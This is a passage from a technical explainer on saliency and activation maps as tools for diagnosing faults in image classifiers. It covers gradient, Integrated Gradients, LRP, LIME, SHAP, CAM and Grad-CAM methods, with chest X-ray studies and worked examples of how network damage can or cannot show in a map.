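# Saliency and activation maps as diagnostics of neural network failure

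## What saliency maps are and how a network can fail

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the parts a neural network's answer depended on. Researchers introduced such maps for deep networks in 2013, when these networks had just overtaken every other method of image recognition and nobody could follow their internal calculations. People soon began using the maps to diagnose failures as well. Developers of medical software, for instance, show a heatmap beside each prediction on the assumption that a doctor will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, call the evidence for that assumption thin. Whether the assumption holds depends on what has gone wrong with the network and what one hopes to learn from the map.

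### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "boxer" or "tiger cat". A computer represents the picture as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

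The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple fixed function to the sum, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The value that comes out for a given picture is the unit's activation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole thing as one nested formula, which for three layers is

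f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the picture written out as a list of numbers, each W holds the weights of one layer, each b holds constants that the layer adds, and φ is the fixed function.

A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It repeatedly compares the network's answers on labelled pictures with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the turn to deep learning in image recognition, has 60 million weights. For *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a close relative of AlexNet on 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. A person can learn almost nothing by reading through millions of weights, so a fault among them is hard to find by inspection.

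Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one activation at each position. The activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map, which keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its top left corner means that the filter responded to something in the top left of the image. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) examined a network whose fifth convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 values. One of these maps responds to the faces of people, cats and lions. The network has no "face" label, but detecting faces helps it assign other labels.

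At the end the network computes one number for each possible label, called the class score, and predicts the label with the highest score. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Most saliency methods work on the score itself, because the probability of one class can rise just because the score of another falls. Suppose the scores for boxer, tiger cat and tennis ball are 5, 3 and 1. The probability of "boxer" is then about 0.87. If the score for "tiger cat" falls to 1, the probability of "boxer" rises to 0.96, though its score is still 5.

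The gradient measures how much the score changes when a value changes slightly. If brightening a certain pixel by one step raises the "boxer" score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.02. The gradient describes only very small changes, so it may not predict what happens when someone covers the pixel completely. It is quick to compute, because a single backward pass through the layers yields the gradient for every pixel at once. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error changes with each weight.

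### What a saliency map shows

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of a dog sitting near a cat to introduce *Grad-CAM*, now among the most common saliency methods. For the same network and photograph, their map for the label "boxer" highlights the dog and their map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat. A map therefore belongs to a particular combination of network, image and label. Maps can serve as a diagnostic because, when the image, label and method stay fixed, a change in the map has to come from a change in the network.

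The colours represent numbers called attributions, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output or influenced it. The simplest way to measure influence is to cover parts of the input and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's prediction at each position. The prediction stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

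Covering and nudging can give different maps, and there is no known correct map to check them against. Wang and colleagues explain that an image has many thousands of pixels but the prediction is one number, so there are infinitely many ways to divide that number among the pixels. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of an octopus photograph that a standard network labels "eel" with a probability of 70%. The plain gradient map resembles the after-image from staring at the sun, a smoothed version marks mostly the animal, and the Grad-CAM map is messier still. This makes diagnosis difficult, since a strange map may be due to a fault in the network or to the method that drew the map.

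People easily confuse saliency maps with two other kinds of picture of a network's internals. One is a plot of raw activations, such as the 256 small grids of Yosinski and colleagues. It shows what the units respond to in an image, whether or not the response matters for the answer. For example, in one of Zeiler and Fergus's test pictures, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, but the answer depended on a dog.

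The other is a synthetic image made to activate a unit strongly. The procedure starts from noise or a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the activation and η is the step size. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure alone tends to produce noisy, unnatural patterns, so practitioners add constraints that keep the image recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes this technique from attribution. A synthetic image shows what part of a network responds to in general, whereas attribution studies which part of a particular example was responsible for the response. A synthetic image may therefore help someone understand a unit, but it cannot explain why the network got a particular X-ray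 wrong.

### From the first maps to a debugging tool

Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, traces the demand for such methods to AlexNet. Earlier interpretable models connected a few meaningful inputs, such as age or heart rate, to the output by simple steps. Deep networks apply long computations to pixels, which mean little individually. Covering parts of the image was a natural first test, but mapping one image this way takes hundreds of runs of the network. The method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) needs only a single backward pass and colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

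Next, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation maps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They weighted each of the last layer's feature maps by how much it counts for one class, then added them up. The weighting turns raw activations into a saliency map by discarding whatever is in the picture but irrelevant to the label. For "brushing teeth", the map highlights the toothbrush. The method needs a network with a particular final stage, and rebuilding existing networks to fit usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues removed that restriction by using gradients as the weights. Later work often cites the two papers by the years of their conference versions, 2016 and 2017.

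Researchers have hoped to use these pictures to find faults for as long as the pictures have existed. Zeiler and Fergus wrote of a "diagnostic role" for their visualisations. When they looked at what the first two layers of AlexNet responded to, they found filters that covered very fine and very coarse detail with little in between, and distortions caused by moving the filters in steps that were too large. They made the filters smaller and the steps shorter, and accuracy improved. However, their evidence came from pictures of features, not from saliency maps.

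The best early case for the maps themselves is in the Grad-CAM paper, which trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from that search but reached only 82% on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. This led to a count of the pictures by gender, which found that 78% of those of doctors showed men and 93% of those of nurses showed women. The paper then added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test.

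In another experiment in the same paper, changes too small for a person to see made the network give "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 for a photograph of a boxer and a cat. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals correctly. The paper presents this as robustness, which is accurate if the maps are used to find objects. But they are close to useless as a warning sign, because the map for "boxer" looked normal even though the network had failed completely.

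### Ways a network can be impaired

The doctor–nurse network's fault came from training, since its weights were undamaged and the pictures it received were ordinary. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the weights, or the input at the time of use. The same division applies to impairments in general, meaning any change or defect that makes a network's answers worse.

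Weights can be damaged in several ways. A lesion sets chosen weights or units to zero, much as an injury cuts connections in a brain. Pruning also removes weights, but to make the network smaller, ideally without losing accuracy. Randomising replaces learned weights with random numbers, which erases what training put there. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a bug in the code can do this by accident. Researchers do it deliberately in the randomisation test, which checks that a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In all these cases, if a copy of the intact network survives, investigators can run the same picture through both versions and compare the maps.

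No such copy exists when training has taught the network the wrong thing. One way this happens is through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Wang and colleagues retell a well-known example in which a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Training rewarded the use of this cue, so the network can score well on test pictures from the same source. To recognise the fault in a map, somebody has to know that snow is not part of a wolf. Wrong labels cause a less obvious version of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures, and the network still classified 88% of test pictures correctly, against 94% for one trained with clean labels.

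In the remaining cases, the network works as well as before, but the input does not suit it. The image may be noisy, tampered with, or show something absent from the training images. Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at ordinary rooms with none of the network's 1,000 classes in view, expecting steady, low probabilities. Instead, the probabilities varied significantly with tiny changes in the input, often from camera noise alone. Unfamiliar inputs can also expose an existing fault. For example, an X-ray classifier that has learned patterns specific to its own hospital may do no visible harm until another hospital installs it.

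### Three jobs for a diagnostic

Someone who suspects a fault in a network may want to know whether anything has changed, which answers are wrong, or why they are wrong. Detecting a change only requires that the impaired network's maps differ from the intact network's maps by more than chance would explain. Identifying wrong answers requires that a network's maps for wrong answers differ from its maps for right ones, and that the difference be visible without knowing the correct labels. Explaining an error requires a map that singles out the cue that drove the score.

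A method can do any one of these and fail at the rest. If damage made every map noisier by the same amount, a comparison with the intact network would reveal it, but the noise would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A measure of confidence might separate them fairly well without indicating the cause of the errors. Finding the cause also doesn't establish which answers are wrong. A network that identifies doctors by their hair also does so when the doctor is a man and the answer is correct, so its map can show the same misplaced emphasis whether the answer is right or wrong.

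In a recent large study, Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. When they randomised the final layer of their convolutional network, its new maps were almost unrelated to the old ones (a correlation of 0.03). At Stanford, the maps for five of the six findings they could compare were less concentrated on the chest than at the training hospital. But at the training hospital, this concentration did not separate false alarms from correct detections. It scored 0.484 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The margin, which is the distance between the class score and the threshold for a positive finding, scored 0.646. In Hanoi, concentration scored 0.618 and the margin scored 0.685.

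Individual examples can make saliency maps look more useful for diagnosing errors than broader evidence suggests. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) shows the map of a handwritten 4 shifting when a small network misreads the digit as a 9, and takes this as direct evidence that the error and the shift go together. A few digits cannot establish that without a measure of how often the map also shifts when the network is right. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a more class-sensitive kind of map, cites reports that existing methods often produce indistinguishable maps for correct and incorrect predictions.

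An informative map is useful only if it changes someone's judgement of the network. In the Grad-CAM paper, 54 online workers compared two networks using only their maps, on pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, and on average they rated the more accurate network as more reliable. Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people, but showed them the predicted labels along with the maps and asked whether they would recommend the network for sale. Most of those who saw a network that had learned a shortcut noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but they were still unsure whether to reject the network. Participants rejected a network with a randomised top layer much more firmly, usually because its labels were wrong and rarely because of its maps.

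## How the maps are computed

Damage to a network can change a saliency map only if the map depends on the damaged part. Some methods use every weight between the pixels and the class score, some use little more than the last layer, and others use only the network's outputs. Methods also differ in what they compare the image with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method is free of such assumptions. Two methods can therefore disagree even about an undamaged network. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical feature rankings).

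### Gradients

Simonyan and colleagues started from the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear formula approximates its class score z:

z(x) ≈ w·x + b, where wᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ at x₀

The plain gradient map shows the size of each wᵢ and ignores its sign. A colour pixel has three wᵢ, one for each colour channel, and the map shows the largest of their sizes.

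The backward pass that computes w starts at the class score and works back to the pixels, multiplying by the weights of each layer. At each ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, the gradient passes through units whose input was positive and stops at units whose input was negative. The map therefore depends on weights in every layer, but only along paths through active units. Removing a connection to a unit that is inactive for this image does not change the map, provided the unit stays inactive. Shifting the bias of the class score does not change the map either, because adding a constant to the score does not change its gradient.

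How gradients are displayed also affects the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. Ignoring the sign gave them clearer maps for photographs, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest and can make the map almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Anyone comparing an intact network with a damaged one has to make these choices beforehand and apply them to both.

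Even so, plain gradient maps look speckled. The scattered pixels might really matter to the network, or the gradient might fluctuate so much that its value at any one image means little. To investigate, Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from an image to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps M of many noisy copies:

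SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + noiseⱼ)

*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the saliency maps of noisy copies of an image to produce a sharper map. It recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. The results were judged by eye, and the paper concedes that the sharpening could have other causes. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the method also adds noise of its own because, by its estimate, up to 12.6% of the noisy copies contain values that no valid image can have.

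Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image can faintly reveal damage to a unit that is inactive for the original image, because the unit may be active for some of the copies. But the random noise also makes two maps of the same network differ slightly, so a fair comparison between two networks uses the same noisy copies for both.

### Saturation and the choice of baseline

A gradient can be zero even though the feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

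f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map marks the input as irrelevant, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This problem, called saturation, may occur in a real classifier when there is so much evidence for a class that slightly changing any one pixel doesn't change the output.

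Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black image. It fades the image in from the baseline, computes the gradient at each stage, and averages:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the network's output for the class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

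The attributions always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which usually comes within 5% of the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the total and add steps if it is inaccurate.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example is 1 instead of 0, the output is the same at both ends of the path and the attribution falls to zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Even if a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map can never highlight the ball. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average image,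 a blurred copy of the image, and images drawn from the training data.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, but warn that this is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph served as the baseline, the map would contain traces of the microscope. A good baseline should contain no signal, and both a black image and pure noise meet this condition.

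The chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues that shows how arbitrary the choice of baseline can be. They added the same constant to every image and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it out. The original and adjusted networks gave the same predictions and had the same gradients, but their attributions could still differ. With a fixed baseline, the attributions can differ because the shift changes xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline.

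Damage to a network can also change its output for the baseline, which changes the sum of the attributions even if the output for the image being explained stays the same. Suppose that a lesion raises the output for a black image from 0 to 0.3 and leaves the output for an X-ray at 0.8. The attributions for the X-ray then add up to 0.5 instead of 0.8. Before comparing maps from the intact and damaged networks, one should therefore check both networks' outputs for the baseline.

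Integrated Gradients can show faults that a gradient at the image would miss, because it includes units that are active anywhere along the path from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues used it to find a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

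### Changing the backward pass

Other methods change the rules of the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which passes a value back through a ReLU only if that value and the ReLU's input on the forward pass are both positive.

Suppose three units had inputs of 2, −1 and 3 and receive gradients of 0.4, 1.1 and −0.5 from above. Plain backpropagation sets the gradient to zero where the input was negative, so it passes on 0.4, 0 and −0.5. Deconvolution, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, sets negative gradients to zero whatever the input, so it passes on 0.4, 1.1 and 0. Guided backpropagation applies both rules and passes on 0.4, 0 and 0. Springenberg and colleagues say that the result is not a true gradient.

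*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out in such a map only if it connects to the output by a route on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The maps are sharp, but they don't directly show damage that adds evidence against a class, because the method discards negative values. Like the plain gradient, the method gives zero where the network is saturated. Smilkov and colleagues found that it often failed on images with a uniform background. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained nearly identical maps for the two animals in the photograph of a boxer and a cat. The maps depend more on the edges in the picture than on the network's weights, so they detect damage poorly.

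Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the score itself back instead of a gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a way to divide a classifier's output among the pixels. Each unit j has a relevance Rⱼ, which it distributes among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

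Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight from i to j. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 3 and 1. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) notes that the denominator keeps the total relevance the same from one layer to the next.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the unit passes back 120 and −116. A tiny change in one weight could then alter the map greatly. The ε-rule therefore adds a small number, ε, to the denominator. If ε is 0.1, the values fall to 60 and −58, but they add up to 2 instead of 4, so half of the relevance is lost. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses this fairly large ε to obtain a smoother map. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions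 and would give all of the relevance to the first unit, which hides the second unit's nearly equal negative contribution.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the basic LRP rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. LRP's dependence on the weights and activations in every layer therefore does not necessarily make it a better detector of damage than the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues' own example of saturation has a zero gradient at x = 2, so the product with the input is also zero, although they credit LRP with avoiding saturation. *Not Just a Black Box* also proposes DeepLIFT, which handles this case better because it compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains that this difference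 carries information back even where the gradient is zero.

LRP and DeepLIFT also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input. LRP and DeepLIFT assigned the two networks different attributions, while Integrated Gradients assigned them the same ones. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the other methods that depend only on the function a network computes.

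Sundararajan and colleagues regard a map's dependence on how the network is constructed as a defect, and they have a good case when the map is meant to explain an answer. But this dependence might be useful when the aim is only to detect whether a network has changed. If damage leaves every output the same, for instance because two altered weights compensate for each other, Integrated Gradients cannot reveal it, whereas LRP may. However, LRP may also flag a harmless change.

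### Changing the image

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs. They can therefore detect damage anywhere in the network if it changes how the output responds to altered images, but they do not show where the damage is.

Occlusion, the grey-square method of Zeiler and Fergus, gives a patch P the attribution

a(P) = z(x) − z(x with P covered)

Covering parts of the image avoids the problem of very small changes but has its own form of saturation. Suppose a network gives "car" a score of 5 as soon as it detects either a wheel or a headlight. Covering one of them leaves the score at 5, so neither appears in the map. If damage stopped the network from detecting headlights, the wheel would appear in the map for the first time, because the score would now depend on it.

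The covered image is also unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this alone may lower the score, even if the covered part was irrelevant. The size and colour of the patch therefore affect the map.

LIME covers many parts at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Chapagai and colleagues first divided each X-ray into superpixels, which are small regions of similar neighbouring pixels. They then made 1,000 versions with different superpixels set to zero and ran the network on each. Finally, they fitted

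output ≈ v₀ + Σᵢ vᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not. The weight vᵢ is the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered images may all lie in a region where the output is flat, in which case LIME misses an important feature just as the gradient does.

SHAP borrows an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint profit among the members of a team. It adds the parts of an image one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Since the order matters, it averages over all possible orders:

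φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of parts already present when part i arrives, and v(S) is the output when only those parts are present. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which have baseline values of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Whichever input arrives first leaves the output at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets ½. Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

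The formula doesn't specify how to compute the output "when only those parts are present", since a network needs a complete image. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to fill in the missing parts. One takes content from reference images, regardless of what the visible parts show. The other uses only content that is plausible given the visible parts, which is much harder to estimate. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent of each other, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other.

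Exact SHAP values require too much computation for images. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels, and adding them one at a time in even one of the possible orders would take 10,000 runs of the network. Chapagai and colleagues instead used expected gradients, an approximation that averages gradients over many baselines, with 50 X-rays as the background and 100 samples per map. Even so, the computation required limited them to at most 500 X-rays per hospital for LIME and SHAP.

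They also compared how strongly the different maps of their convolutional network concentrated on the chest. On this measure, SHAP correlated fairly well with Grad-CAM (0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital), but LIME correlated much less with either (0.06 to 0.45). Someone who used LIME on the damaged network and Grad-CAM on the intact one could easily mistake a difference between methods for damage.

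### Class activation maps and the class score

Class activation maps avoid the long way back to the pixels. They work for networks that end in two simple steps. The first, average pooling, reduces each of the last feature maps Aₖ, with H rows and W columns, to its mean:

Fₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤ,ᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

The second is a linear layer, which multiplies each mean by a weight wₖ for the class and adds a bias b:

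z = Σₖ wₖFₖ + b

The class activation map, or CAM, applies the same weights before the averaging:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the image. In the X-ray network of Chapagai and colleagues, for instance, the grid has 10 by 10 positions and combines 1,024 feature maps.

The map and the score contain the same products in a different order. Adding up the map over all positions gives

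Σᵤ,ᵥ M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Σᵤ,ᵥ Aₖ(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ · HW · Fₖ = HW(z − b)

Zhou and colleagues noted this relation when they introduced the method. They wrote the pooling as a plain sum and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score itself. The relation holds only if the map keeps its negative values.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is not an independent measurement of the decision, because it only shows how the evidence already summed in the score is distributed across the image. A doctor who sees a high score and a bright map therefore doesn't have two separate confirmations. The map does add information about location, since the same total can come from the chest or from a corner of the image.

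The identity also means that any damage to the network that changes z − b must change the total of the raw map. The CAM uses the last layer's weights directly and depends on all earlier layers through the feature maps they produce. But people seldom see the raw map, because software usually rescales it so that the brightest point has the same colour in every picture, which discards the total.

### A worked example

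An example network has two 2 by 2 feature maps, written here row by row with a semicolon between rows. The first, A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0], responds to an object in the top left. The second, A₂ = [1, 1; 1, 1], responds equally everywhere. The class weights are 3 for A₁ and 1 for A₂, and there is no bias.

Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the class score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The CAM's value is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 at the top left and 1 at every other position. The values add up to 16, which is HW × z = 4 × 4, as the identity requires. The object accounts for 13 of the 16, or 81%. A rival class scores 3, so the network gives the right answer.

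Now consider four kinds of damage, each of which makes the rival win:

| Change | Class score | Rival's score | Raw CAM | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | [13, 1; 1, 1] | 81% |
| First weight set to zero | 1 | 3 | [1, 1; 1, 1] | 25% |
| Both weights halved | 2 | 3 | [6.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] | 81% |
| Bias lowered by 2 | 2 | 3 | [13, 1; 1, 1] | 81% |
| Rival's weights damaged so that its score rises | 4 | 5 | [13, 1; 1, 1] | 81% |

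Setting the first weight to zero cuts the only connection that carried information about the object, and the map goes visibly flat. Halving both weights also leads to a wrong answer, but it halves every value in the map, so after rescaling the map is identical to the intact network's. Comparing the raw maps would still reveal the damage, because the peak drops from 13 to 6.5.

When the bias changes, even the raw map stays the same, because the bias has no location and is not part of the map. In the last case, the fault is in the weights of a rival class, so the map for the correct class cannot show it either. The rival class's map would change, but only someone who checked it would notice.

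Rescaling can also hide a lesion. A common version, which Muşat and Andonie (2021) use in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, sets the lowest value in the map to 0 and the highest to 1. For the intact network, the rescaled map is [1, 0; 0, 0]. Setting the second weight to zero instead of the first lowers the class score to 3 and changes the raw CAM to [12, 0; 0, 0], which rescales to the same map.

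### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also works for networks with other final layers. It weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all Z = HW positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤ,ᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and removes negative values:

L(u,v) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v))

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object and located it less accurately.

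In a network that does end in pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is wₖ/HW at every position, so Grad-CAM is the positive part of the CAM divided by HW. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the two maps differed by no more than 0.000016, against a peak value of about 31. In the 2 by 2 example, Grad-CAM gives [3.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25], whose entries add up to the class score of 4.

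Once there are negative values to remove, the total no longer matches. Suppose damage changes the second weight in the example from 1 to −1. The class score falls from 4 to 2 and the rival wins. The CAM becomes [11, −1; −1, −1], but Grad-CAM keeps only the top left value, so the damaged network's map looks better than the intact one's, with 100% of it on the object.

In Grad-CAM, the layers before the chosen layer determine the feature maps' values at each position, while the layers after it affect the result only through the averaged gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues describe these averages as a partial linear approximation of the later layers. If damage to a later layer raises the gradient in one corner of a feature map and lowers it by the same amount in another, the average doesn't change, so the Grad-CAM map doesn't either. The Grad-CAM map can also fade or go blank if the gradients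 vanish, as they may in heavily pruned networks.

Users can compute Grad-CAM at any convolutional layer. Muşat and Andonie computed it at every layer of a network to follow how information becomes more concentrated from one layer to the next. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers distinguish less well between classes. The last convolutional layer is the usual compromise, but it is coarse. In two common networks it has only 14 by 14 positions, each covering a sizeable block of the image. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, but it inherits that method's weak dependence on the network's weights.

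### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

Vision transformers, an alternative to convolutional networks, divide an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, and in each block an operation called attention combines information from different tokens. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and a linear layer computes the class scores from it.

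The transformer of Chapagai and colleagues divides an X-ray into 20 by 20 patches, with 768 numbers for each. To apply Grad-CAM, they treated each of the 768 places in the list as a channel and each patch u as a position:

αₖ = Σᵤ ∂z/∂Aᵤ,ₖ

L(u) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵤ,ₖ)

They took the values A from just before the attention step of the last block, because after that step the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token and their gradients would all be zero. Even so, the map shows only what the class token receives from the patches in the last block. It omits what the class token received in earlier blocks, so damage to those blocks may change the score without a matching change in the map.

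The transformer's maps were weak. Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of the map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a uniform map scores 1. For positive findings, the transformer's median scores were between 0.98 and 1.21, compared with 1.55 to 1.67 for the convolutional network. For 38% of 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the transformer's map lay inside the area radiologists had marked. The rate was 58% for the convolutional network and 89% for other radiologists.

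The transformer was almost as accurate as the convolutional network at the training hospital, so a poor map does not by itself mean a poor network. Its LIME and SHAP maps agreed moderately with each other on how concentrated the evidence was (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but its Grad-CAM maps agreed little with either (0.08 to 0.22). Chapagai and colleagues therefore relied on LIME and SHAP for the transformer. The CAM identity also does not hold for the transformer, because its class score comes from the class token and not from an average over positions.

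## How a change in a map is measured

Two maps of the same image nearly always differ a little, and it is hard to judge by eye whether the difference matters, so researchers use numerical measures. Some compare the damaged network's map with the intact network's map, some compare a map with the region where a person would look, and others test whether the output depends on the highlighted pixels. A map can score well on one kind of measure and badly on another.

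### Agreement with the intact network's map

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each pixel's attribution with its rank, from 1 for the lowest value to n for the highest, and compares the ranks in the two maps. If no values tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. A value of 1 means that both maps put the pixels in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

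The result can depend on whether the attributions keep their signs. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, 3, −1 and −2, and damage changes these to −4, −3, 1 and 2. Every pixel now pushes the class score in the opposite direction, and ρ is −1. If the investigator takes absolute values first, the two maps are identical and ρ is 1. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed the correlation both ways and reached opposite conclusions about Integrated Gradients, whose maps kept their pattern but not their signs when the network's top layers were randomised. Absolute values are enough to show whether the same pixels matter, but the signs are needed to show whether those pixels still push the score in the same direction.

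Rank correlation ignores where the pixels are. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from work on image quality and compares the two maps in small windows, which measured 5 by 5 pixels in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. For a window in map A and the same window in map B,

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

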